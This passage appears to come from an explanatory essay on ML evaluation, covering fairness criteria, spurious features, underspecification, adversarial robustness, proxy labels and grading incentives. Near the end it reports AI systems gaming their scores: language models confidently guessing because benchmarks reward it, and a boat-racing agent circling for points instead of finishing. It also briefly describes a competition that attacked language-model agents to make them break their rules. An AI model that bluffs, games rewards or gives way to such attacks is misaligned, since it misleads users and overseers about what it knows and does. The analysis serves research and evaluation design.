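Kleinberg and colleagues proved the equivalent theorem for scores. When base rates differ, an imperfect predictor can't meet three conditions at once, which are calibration in each group, the same average score in every group for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in every group for people who don't. If these two averages are x and y, a group with base rate p has an average score of y + p(x − y). Two groups whose base rates differ by 18 points, as the lender's do, then have average scores that differ by 18 × (x − y) points. But the average of a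 calibrated score equals the group's base rate, as *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out, so the average scores must differ by 18 points. Then x − y must be 1, so everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

The argument uses calibration only to show that the groups' average scores differ by as much as their base rates do. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that this weaker requirement already conflicts with separation. Asking for approximate fairness does not help much either, because Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Their theorem also applies to scores that human experts assign.

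The theorems still allow a calibrated score to give equal error rates at one particular threshold, even when base rates differ. Suppose a second lender has the same group A, but its other group has 150 applicants, of whom 50 would repay. It gives 60 of them a score of 0.67, of whom 40 repay, and the other 90 a score of 0.11, of whom 10 repay. With a threshold of 0.5, the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate 20% in both groups, and all the scores are calibrated. However, PPV is unequal, since 80% of approved applicants repay in group A and 67% in the other group. The equal error rates also depend on the threshold. At 0.7, the lender would approve nobody from the second group.

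*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports a mistake in how ProPublica's reporters assembled the two-year data set, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. All of these figures depend on recorded offences, which may not measure actual reoffending equally well for each group.

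### The case for accuracy as fairness

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a fair decision-maker estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible, using group membership where it helps, and then applies the same threshold to everyone. As with the hospital's alarm, the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. When the estimates are right and the harms are the same for everyone, this rule makes the best decision for each person given what the decision-maker knows. On their view, the theorems do not reveal a tragic choice between two kinds of fairness.

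Such a rule usually produces unequal error rates, because error rates depend on people far from the threshold. Suppose 100 more people from group A apply to the lender, each with a 1% chance of repaying. The lender refuses them all and treats everybody else as before. Group A's false positive rate still falls from 20% to 6.7%, because the lender has correctly refused 99 more people who would have defaulted. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. It is a good reason not to treat unequal error rates as proof that a lender holds one group to a different standard.

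Calibration is too weak to rule out discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people from certain neighbourhoods. A bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring their income and credit history. If both races default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank refuses creditworthy people in poorer areas. In the lender's case, a score of 0.32 for everyone in group B would be perfectly calibrated and would deny loans to all 32 good borrowers. Minimising squared loss protects group B better here than calibration does, because it rules out this uniform score, whose risk in the group is 0.22, compared with 0.16 for the original scores.

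Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, supports the same side with a thought experiment. Each person is randomly given a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. In Room A, twelve people have coins marked 0.75 and eight have coins marked 0.125. In Room B, ten have coins marked 0.6 and ten have coins marked 0.4. Half the people in each room will get heads, so the base rates are equal.

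If the coins land in the expected proportions, the algorithm is right for 80% of the people in room A and 60% of those in room B. The false positive rates are 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, the algorithm satisfies only calibration within groups. But no better algorithm exists, and it is hard to see how this one wrongs anyone because of the room they are in. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten criteria is necessary for fairness. Long (2020) also argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that equality of false positive rates doesn't track anything about fairness.

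Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that Hedden's example leaves out what is troubling about real predictions. Anyone can find a coin's chance of heads by tossing it many times, but a court can't repeatedly release the same defendant to measure the risk, so it estimates the risk from what other, similar people did. They hold that people have a right, though not an absolute one, to be treated as individuals, and that predictions from other people's data may violate it. Such predictions may therefore have to meet conditions that coin labels do not, possibly including equalized odds. This objection limits what Hedden's example shows about real predictions, but it takes a further argument to show that equal error rates would repair the wrong, because the people an algorithm misjudges would still be judged by other people's conduct.

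*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) offers another reply, that predictive parity concerns what a decision-maker should believe about a person, while error rates bear on whether people are treated fairly. Hellman regards an unequal ratio of false positives to false negatives as a sign of possible unfairness, but doesn't strictly require the ratios to be equal. Hedden accepts that violations of his ten criteria can be evidence of unfairness. The two positions are closer in practice than in theory, since both would have an auditor investigate a large difference in error rates. The auditor could then ask whether the group's data are less informative than they need to be, a question that doesn't arise for labelled coins.

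Defenders of group calibration, the surviving criterion, often say that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that every person belongs to many groups. Of the 80 applicants in group B with a score of 0.2, 16 would repay. If 12 of these 16 are among the 40 younger applicants and 4 are among the 40 older ones, the true repayment rates are 30% and 10%. The score is then calibrated for group B but wrong for both age groups within it, and the lender can't tell from calibration alone which group to consider when judging a particular applicant. Hu notes that only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. This undermines the claim that calibration by race alone guarantees equal treatment, but it does not favour equal error rates, which are also averages over chosen groups. If anything, it is a reason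 to want more accurate predictions for each person.

### What equal treatment costs in accuracy

The lender's most accurate model already meets sufficiency, but meeting either of the other two criteria would lower accuracy. To equalise both error rates with the same scores, the lender has to make some decisions at random, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. The most accurate way is to refuse about a third of the applicants in group A who score 0.8 and to approve about 8% of those in group B who score 0.2. The true positive rate is then 54% and the false positive rate 13.5% in both groups, and overall accuracy falls from 80% to 73%. The chance of approval rises by only four percentage points for good borrowers in group B and falls by 26 for those in group A. Equal approval rates would reduce accuracy further, to 71%.

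This example supports Corbett-Davies and Goel's warning that equalising error rates can mean knowingly misjudging people in both groups. In an expanded version of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extend the criticism to college admissions. They prove that when a college wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class, common fairness criteria almost always lead to a policy that does worse on both goals than some other available policy. One of the criteria they study would require the college to admit every applicant with the same probability. They recommend deciding openly how much weight to give each goal and designing the policy to match.

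Practice has not followed the critics. A 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) notes that widely used fairness-checking software, including Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, still compares the criticised measures across groups.

How much accuracy a fairer model loses also depends on the data used to test it. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, trained BERT, an early language model, to predict whether readers would find an Amazon review helpful. They altered common words in the reviews to create two artificial groups, and group was correlated with helpfulness in the original training data. They then rebalanced the data to remove this correlation. When each model was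 tested on the kind of data used to train it, rebalancing reduced the gap in equalized odds from 0.54 to 0.06 and accuracy from 65.8% to 57.4%. On a common test set without the correlation, however, the rebalanced model was slightly more accurate, at 58.3% against 55.8%, and its accuracy for the worst-served group was 40% instead of 9%.

In a second experiment, Schrouff and colleagues trained models to recognise whether a handwritten digit was small or large, and added a coloured band that usually gave away the answer. Rebalancing reduced accuracy from 94% to 87% on images like those the models were trained on, but raised it from 72% to 88% on images where the band was uninformative. The models had lost a shortcut that worked only in the original data. But if a lender's groups of borrowers really do repay at different rates, and will continue to, the correlation also holds where the model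 will be used, so rebalancing would reduce accuracy there.

Low risk is a weaker safeguard when a lender uses a general-purpose language model, because Liu and colleagues' bound depends on low excess risk at predicting repayment. Developers train a language model to predict text and to earn high grades for its answers, and success at either doesn't limit how far its repayment estimates can be from the best achievable ones. Removing the applicant's group from an application doesn't guarantee that the model ignores it, since a name, an address or a turn of phrase may reveal it. The lender would have to compare the model's scores with actual repayments in each group before it could claim even that the model is calibrated.

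## Is the most accurate model robust when inputs change or are hostile?

In the Waterbirds data set, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, by design. A model can label most of the birds correctly by using only the background. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the answer in the data but has no stable connection with it, since waterbirds such as ducks can also be found on land.

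### How average loss rewards spurious features

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trained an image classifier on Waterbirds by the standard method of minimising average loss. The model recognised 99.7% of landbirds on land but 57.3% of waterbirds on land, the lowest accuracy of the four bird-and-background groups.

Kumar then looked for the training images that the background rule doesn't fit, without using background labels. The method blurs each training image and flags it if the model's answer changes. The reasoning is that the network handles typical images with one shared rule, which survives blurring, but memorises each exception separately, so its answers to those change easily. Blurring changed the answer for about 70% of the birds on mismatched backgrounds and for at most 7.3% of the others. Kumar retrained the model so that it saw the flagged and unflagged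 images of each species equally often, and accuracy for waterbirds on land rose to 80.8%. These figures come from one data set and a single run of each method.

| | Training images | Ordinary training | Rebalanced by blurring | Rebalanced with true background labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
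| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |
| Average, weighted by training images | | 97.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| Average on the test set | | 85.8% | 88.9% | 92.3% |

The models rank in opposite orders on the two averages, as models did on the two kinds of test image in Schrouff and colleagues' experiment with coloured bands. Mismatched backgrounds are far more common in the test set than in the training images.

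Even the most accurate possible predictor may rely on an image's background. Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, that a bird's visible shape indicates the right answer 90% of the time, and that the background does so 95% of the time, independently of the shape. When the two disagree, the background is more likely to be right, by odds of 19 to 9. The most accurate predictor therefore always follows the background and is right 95% of the time. If birds later appear on either background at random, its accuracy falls to 50%, while a model that used only shape would still be right 90% of the time. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that a model with the lowest possible risk (expected loss) can be nearly perfect on one distribution and fail on another.

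*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink with which doctors had marked the lesions they thought cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate possible model had to use the ink. But a clinic using the model for diagnosis will usually photograph the lesion before any doctor has marked it.

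In many other vision tasks, the object itself contains enough information that the best achievable predictor could ignore the background, but training may not find that predictor. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains that neural networks tend to rely on simple cues, such as textures and watermarks, rather than complex ones that matter more. A test set from the same source as the training data usually contains the same cues, so the problem doesn't show up in the test score. For example, one pneumonia-detection model relied on markers that differed between hospitals and happened to correlate with how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

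Kumar's rebalanced model also came from minimising an average loss, with different weights on the images. As in the coin game, it is hard to know in advance which cases need more weight. Delzer and Bender found that many correction methods need group labels, which people often can't supply. They also found that an automatic labelling tool worked poorly when the rare groups were very small. Validation sets also contained too few examples from these groups for developers to choose reliably between models.

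Large, varied training sets have not removed the problem. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected image questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept 124 in which a spurious feature seemed to be the cause. For example, an umbrella can lead a model to say that it is raining although the sun is visible. They generated new images with the same features and tested 15 models. OpenAI's o3 answered 85.5% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 50.0% of those about the generated images and 29.0% of the original 124. Random guessing would score 40.7%.

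Yang and colleagues selected these questions because models failed on them, so the low scores don't show how often spurious features mislead models in normal use. Human reviewers attributed only 194 of GPT-4o's 11,225 errors to such features, although a strict filter had already removed most candidates. Training a smaller model on the generated images raised its accuracy from about 35% to 78% on spurious features it had not seen before. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 percentage points, which suggests that it had been using spurious features to answer some of them correctly.

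### Does accuracy on familiar data carry over to new data?

Models that do well on data from the same distribution as their training data (in-distribution) usually do well on data from other distributions (out-of-distribution) too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each on both kinds of data. They rescaled the accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Plotted against each other, the rescaled accuracies fell almost exactly on a straight line for many pairs of data sets.

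In tests on photographs and satellite images, models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on new data, although most were less accurate on the new data than on the familiar data. Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, accuracy on familiar images explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected set. For satellite images, it explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on images from later years, measured in the region where accuracy was lowest. More training data, longer training and different model sizes changed accuracy on both familiar and new data, but rarely changed the relationship between the two.

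Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical explanation. Suppose each input is a list of d numbers, and the inputs of two classes form clouds centred on opposite points, with noise of size σ. In the new data, the distance between the centres has changed by a factor α and the noise by a factor γ, and the centres have also moved by a distance β in opposite directions along a line Δ. For a linear model whose weights θ have length 1, the accuracies are related as follows:

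Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ)

The term θ·Δ measures how closely the shift lines up with the features the model uses, on a scale from −1 to 1. A shift in a random direction has a θ·Δ of about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. The last term then almost vanishes, leaving a straight line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data gets about 82% on new data, and one with 99% gets about 95%.

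Accuracy on familiar inputs is a much less reliable guide to accuracy on changed inputs for some kinds of change. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from another hospital, which stained and photographed its slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar samples scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% on the new ones. Even the type of noise added to an image can matter. When they added random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, familiar accuracy explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy images, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs.

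Minimising average loss can also work as well as methods designed for changing inputs. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training algorithms on seven datasets and found that ordinary average-loss training, carefully implemented, matched the best of the others. This is good evidence for a developer choosing a training method, but it doesn't show that the resulting model is safe to use at a new hospital.

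Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, follow a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.8 between the 15 models' accuracy on ordinary questions and their accuracy on the generated images with spurious features, but every model lost at least 30 points on the generated images. *OODBench* (2026) used two scoring models to pick out unfamiliar image data, and most of the vision-language models it tested lost 20% to 30% of their accuracy on the data both picked.

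### When the best model on average is worse for most patients

A strong correlation over a whole data set can hide the opposite correlation in part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to judge whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. They trained the models on images from four collections and tested them on 71,433 new images from a fifth. Models that were more accurate on familiar images also tended to be more accurate on the new ones, with a correlation of 0.86.

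Salaudeen and colleagues then searched the new X-rays for subsets on which the correlation was as low as possible. On one subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so the models that had done better on familiar images tended to do worse on these.

Both correlations can hold at once because average accuracy depends on the size of the changes as well as on how many patients they affect. If a new model lowers accuracy by one point for 77% of patients and raises it by ten points for the other 23%, overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points, and a hospital that looks only at the average will switch to the new model.

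Several checks suggest that the negative correlation was not a chance result of searching so many possible subsets. It held for models not used in the search, including models with a different architecture. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets of the images and was near zero on the most difficult images. The subsets with a negative correlation ranged from 6% of a collection of sketches to about 75% of the X-rays. The chest X-ray models that improved overall did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest, or with conditions of the lining of the lungs.

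Jarvis, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, warning that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That range covers all the data sets, including the sketches. Her claim is also stronger than the correlations support, since a correlation of −0.60 means that better models tend to do worse, not that the best one comes last. A hospital may also find it hard to recognise the affected patients in advance. One group of lung-lining conditions was present in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all X-rays, too small a difference to identify individual patients.

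Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models that they had not trained on any of these images. For these models, accuracy on familiar images and on the selected subsets rose together, with a correlation of 0.94 for the X-rays. They caution against reading this as robustness, because the models may have seen both sets in training, or neither.

### Why equal scores can hide different models

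The models discussed so far differed in accuracy as well as behaviour, but D'Amour and colleagues studied models with the same accuracy. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on the same test. The developer then can't tell from the test score which of these models the process has returned.

Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days, so early cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 a day both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 0.7 and D is 2, so both versions fit the early case counts equally well. But the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak, and the second predicts about 5%. Fitting the early data more accurately can't show which version is right, so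 forecasters need outside information, such as how long patients stay infectious.

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same neural network several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They confirmed that the resulting models had nearly equal test scores, then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover.

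Fifty image classifiers made in this way had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 24 times as large. The small differences in accuracy on ordinary photographs did not usefully predict which models would do better on the damaged images. A larger type of model, trained on much more data, was more accurate on both, but its accuracy on some kinds of damage still varied far more than its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

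Ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina also showed this problem. They differed more from one another in performance on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the models had almost identical calibration on all four familiar types of camera but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with the new camera could not have used their test results to choose between them.

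D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a model that rates how similar two sentences are. All the versions agreed about equally well with human judgements, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. To test for gender stereotypes, the researchers measured whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", did the same for other occupations, and compared the results with the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on gender far more than others. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) reports a similar result for models that predict kidney injury, which varied in how much they relied on signs of how the hospital operates rather than on the patient's physiology.

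These results are compatible with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found when they compared models over a wide range of accuracy. A model with 95% accuracy will usually do better on new photographs than one with 70%. But a developer choosing a final model is often comparing candidates within a fraction of a point of each other, and such small differences may be almost no help in predicting which will do best on new data. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* that accuracy on familiar data can't identify the model that will work best on new data unless the developer makes further assumptions. They deliberately trained models to rely on different features, and obtained three that gave the same answers to most questions about images but used different parts of the picture.

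Underspecification can also help developers. If many models are equally accurate, some may be more robust or fairer, and a developer who tests for those properties can choose one of these models without losing accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that requiring such properties need not reduce performance on familiar data.

### What equal scores mean for individuals

Two models with the same accuracy can classify the same person differently. Suppose a lender trains two models that each correctly classify 800 of 1,000 applicants but disagree on 100. Exactly one model is right on each of those 100, and since their totals are equal, each is right on 50. The lender's choice of model doesn't affect accuracy, but it determines which of these 100 people get a loan.

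Models with similar accuracy can disagree on individual inputs, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Among the 50 image classifiers studied by D'Amour and colleagues, two models disagreed on average on 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of photographs showing objects in unusual settings. Higher accuracy limits this disagreement. Whenever two models disagree, at least one must be wrong, so two models with an error rate of ε can disagree on at most 2ε of inputs. The larger and more accurate models disagreed on 6% of the ordinary photographs.

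The lender could reasonably defend using either model, since neither is more accurate and so nobody is worse off on average. But that gives a refused applicant no reason for the refusal if an equally good model would have approved her. This is worse if many lenders buy the same model, because she will then get the same arbitrary refusal from all of them. A lender can reduce the arbitrariness by averaging several models or by having a person review the cases where they disagree. Both cost money, and a lender that looks only at a single accuracy score has no reason to spend it.

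The random seed can also affect the score itself. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments, each with 100 seeds, on image classification and the forecasting of series such as electricity data, traffic and weather. They measured the gap between the best and worst runs in each experiment, and examined whether it was smaller for models with better average performance.

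In forecasting, more accurate models also tended to be more consistent across seeds, with a moderate correlation of 0.42. For image classification, Coakley and Gundersen found no reliable relationship between accuracy and consistency across different models and data sets. Yet when they trained one image classifier for longer, its average accuracy rose from 76% to 91% and the gap between its best and worst runs shrank from 11 points to about 1. Improving a particular model may therefore make it more consistent across seeds, but a buyer can't infer consistency from the average score.

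Forecasting models also produced more unusually bad runs than image classification models, at 2.8 in every 100 compared with 1.0. A developer can usually catch such a run because it does badly on the ordinary test. The differences that D'Amour and colleagues found are harder to deal with because they don't show up on that test.

### Why hostile inputs are different

The changes discussed so far, such as a new camera or a different hospital, happen independently of the model. An attacker studies the model, or at least tries inputs on it, to choose ones that make it fail. The risk R(f) averages over a fixed distribution of inputs, but under attack the distribution depends on f. An attacker who finds a single failing input can also submit it repeatedly, so Bε does not bound the damage for any finite B.

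The equation of Miller and colleagues shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters. Suppose a model has 97.7% accuracy on familiar data, so Φ⁻¹ of its accuracy is 2, and suppose α and γ are 1 and the centres move by three times the noise. If d is 10,000 and the direction is random, the last term is about 0.03 in size, and accuracy changes by less than a quarter of a percentage point. If an attacker who knows θ chooses a shift of the same size in the direction opposite to θ, then θ·Δ is −1, the last term is −3, and accuracy falls to 16%.

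D'Amour and colleagues analysed a related case, a simple type of neural network with a random first layer. Two such networks that differ only in their random numbers have practically the same risk on familiar data, but a small shift designed against one can triple its risk while hardly affecting the other. In this setting, the weakness an attacker exploits comes from an arbitrary choice in training, and testing on familiar data does not reveal it.

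To measure robustness against small changes, researchers replace the ordinary loss with the worst loss that an attacker can cause:

robust risk = E[max ℓ(f(x + change), y)]

The maximum covers all changes up to a certain size, such as slightly altering every pixel of an image. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs the model still gets right after the most damaging of these changes. A model that minimises ordinary risk doesn't necessarily minimise robust risk, and the two goals can conflict.

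### Does robustness cost accuracy?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which the conflict between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. The answer y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Many weak features each equal ηy, where η is a small number, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

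Weak features are almost useless individually but very informative together. If η is 0.03 and there are 10,000 weak features, their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. A model that minimises ordinary risk will therefore rely on them.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here. This change is tiny compared with the noise in each weak feature and can't reverse the sign of the strong one, but it can shift the weak features' average from +0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then look exactly as they would if the answer were the opposite. A model that relies on their average is wrong 99.9% of the time, while one that uses only the strong feature is still right 95% of the time.

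No cleverer model can avoid the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a model's ordinary error rate is ε, then

robust accuracy ≤ ε × p/(1 − p)

This trade-off arises because attacked inputs look the same as certain ordinary ones. In 95% of attacked inputs, the strong feature is right and the weak features point the wrong way. In the 5% of ordinary inputs that look the same as these, the strong feature is wrong and the weak features are right. The model can't distinguish the two kinds, so whenever it answers one correctly it must get the other wrong. Because 95% is 19 times 5%, a model can gain 19 points of robust accuracy for each point of ordinary accuracy it gives up.

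When p is 95%, a model with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and a model with 99.9% ordinary accuracy at most 1.9%. A model with 95% robust accuracy must have an ordinary error rate of at least 5%. More training data would not help, because the bound applies to every possible model.

The theorem depends on the attacker being able to make one class look like the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues tested this on real images in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020). In several standard data sets, they found that images from different classes were separated by more than twice the size of the attacks researchers usually study.

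A model can be both accurate and robust when images from different classes are far enough apart. Suppose the attacker can move an image by less than r, and images from different classes are always at least 2r apart. An attacked image is then less than r from its original and more than r from any image in another class, so a rule that gives each input the label of the nearest original image will be right on every original and every attacked version. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness isn't inherent in such data, and that robust models lose accuracy because of shortcomings in the training methods.

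This reply is convincing for small changes to clear photographs, but it doesn't extend to every task. Two loan applicants with identical records may have different outcomes, so there is no distance between the classes. Even when a model that is both accurate and robust exists, a developer who looks only at ordinary accuracy may not find it. Miller and colleagues note that models with similar accuracy on familiar data can differ widely in robust accuracy, depending on their training.

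*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition to make language-model agents break their rules. How well an agent resisted attacks had only a limited correlation with the size or capability of its model. Attacks that worked on one model also often worked on others, unlike the shift in D'Amour and colleagues' simple network, so switching to another model with an equal score may offer little protection. Developers can train a model on known attacks, but attackers can then look for inputs that the training left out.

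## Is the system scored on what people want from it?

A model can be accurate, robust and equally reliable for every group and still predict the wrong thing. What people want from a system is often hard to measure, so developers score it on a proxy target, something measurable that seems close enough. Where the two differ, minimising risk makes the system better at the proxy. More test data doesn't expose the problem, because the test labels come from the same proxy.

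### Predicting cost instead of illness

Health systems in the United States use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms, which affected millions of patients. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

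The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Sick people usually cost more to treat, so cost looks like a reasonable substitute for illness, and it is easy to obtain. But Black patients had less access to care, and health systems spent less on them than on white patients with the same needs. The algorithm therefore rated them as healthier than equally sick white patients.

Suppose two patients have the same illnesses. The first costs $10,000 a year, and the second, who lives far from a clinic and misses appointments, costs $7,000. A perfect predictor of cost gives them exactly these scores. If the programme accepts everyone above $8,000, it takes the first patient and leaves out the second, who would have to become sicker to qualify. An auditor who compares the scores with actual spending will find no error for either patient and perfect calibration, because this comparison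 tests how well the scores predict cost, not how well they reflect illness.

A more accurate model would not have solved the problem, because health systems did spend less on Black patients at the same level of need, and better cost predictions would have reproduced that difference more exactly. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

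Changing the label helped. When the researchers trained a model on the same data to predict active chronic conditions instead of total cost, Black patients made up a much larger share of its highest-risk group. They also worked with the algorithm's developer on a label that combined health with cost, which removed most of the difference in illness between Black patients and others with the same score. The patients, inputs and training method did not have to change. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that convenient proxies that seem to work may be an important source of bias in many other settings.

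### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models make things up partly because most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is better than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an honest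 "I don't know" may score below a fair answer containing invented facts. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still scores better than admitting ignorance whenever the search finds nothing.

Training can lead a model to make false statements even before anyone grades its answers. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is also a proxy if people want true statements. Suppose the training text has no errors, and 20% of the birthdays it mentions appear exactly once. Facts that appear only once suggest that many similar facts are missing, and a model can't work out the missing birthdays because they follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained on this text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already reached a similar result in a simpler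 setting, for models that predict text well.

A model that exactly matched the distribution of error-free text would make no false statements, but training it would take a prohibitively large amount of data. So the good performance that developers can reach on this proxy is not enough to make a model truthful.

Later training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions, but it can add others. Developers often reward answers that human raters prefer, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that this can reward a confident answer whether or not it is correct.

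### What changes when errors cost points

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in the instructions for each question, how confident it must be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

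This is positive only if p is greater than t, so a model maximises its expected score by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 50% confidence, the expected score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so the model should abstain. At 90% confidence, it is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model should answer.

Penalising wrong answers can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose two models correctly answer the same 700 of 1,000 questions. On the remaining 300, one outputs "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 60 right and 240 wrong.

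| Confidence threshold | Penalty per error | Cautious model | Bluffing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 700 | 760 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 700 | 520 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 700 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 700 | −1,400 |

A leaderboard with ordinary grading ranks the bluffing model first, although about a quarter of its answers are false. The lower rows use the same two models and change only the loss.

It also matters that the instructions state the threshold, because otherwise a model has to use some level of caution that will be wrong for some users. With the threshold stated, a single model can be the best at every threshold by adjusting when it abstains. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration and leave open whether existing models have it. An auditor can test for it by comparing a model's answers and errors at different thresholds, without asking the model to state a probability.

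"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding penalties for wrong answers to tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which checks whether a model can repair software. It argues that a separate test for hallucination would change little as long as most influential tests still reward guessing. The change depends on the people who run leaderboards as much as on the mathematics. A developer who trains a more cautious model before the leaderboards change will see the model's scores fall.

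### Agents that do the task and agents that seek the grade

Grading affects a model more directly when developers use the grade for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early failure in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race.

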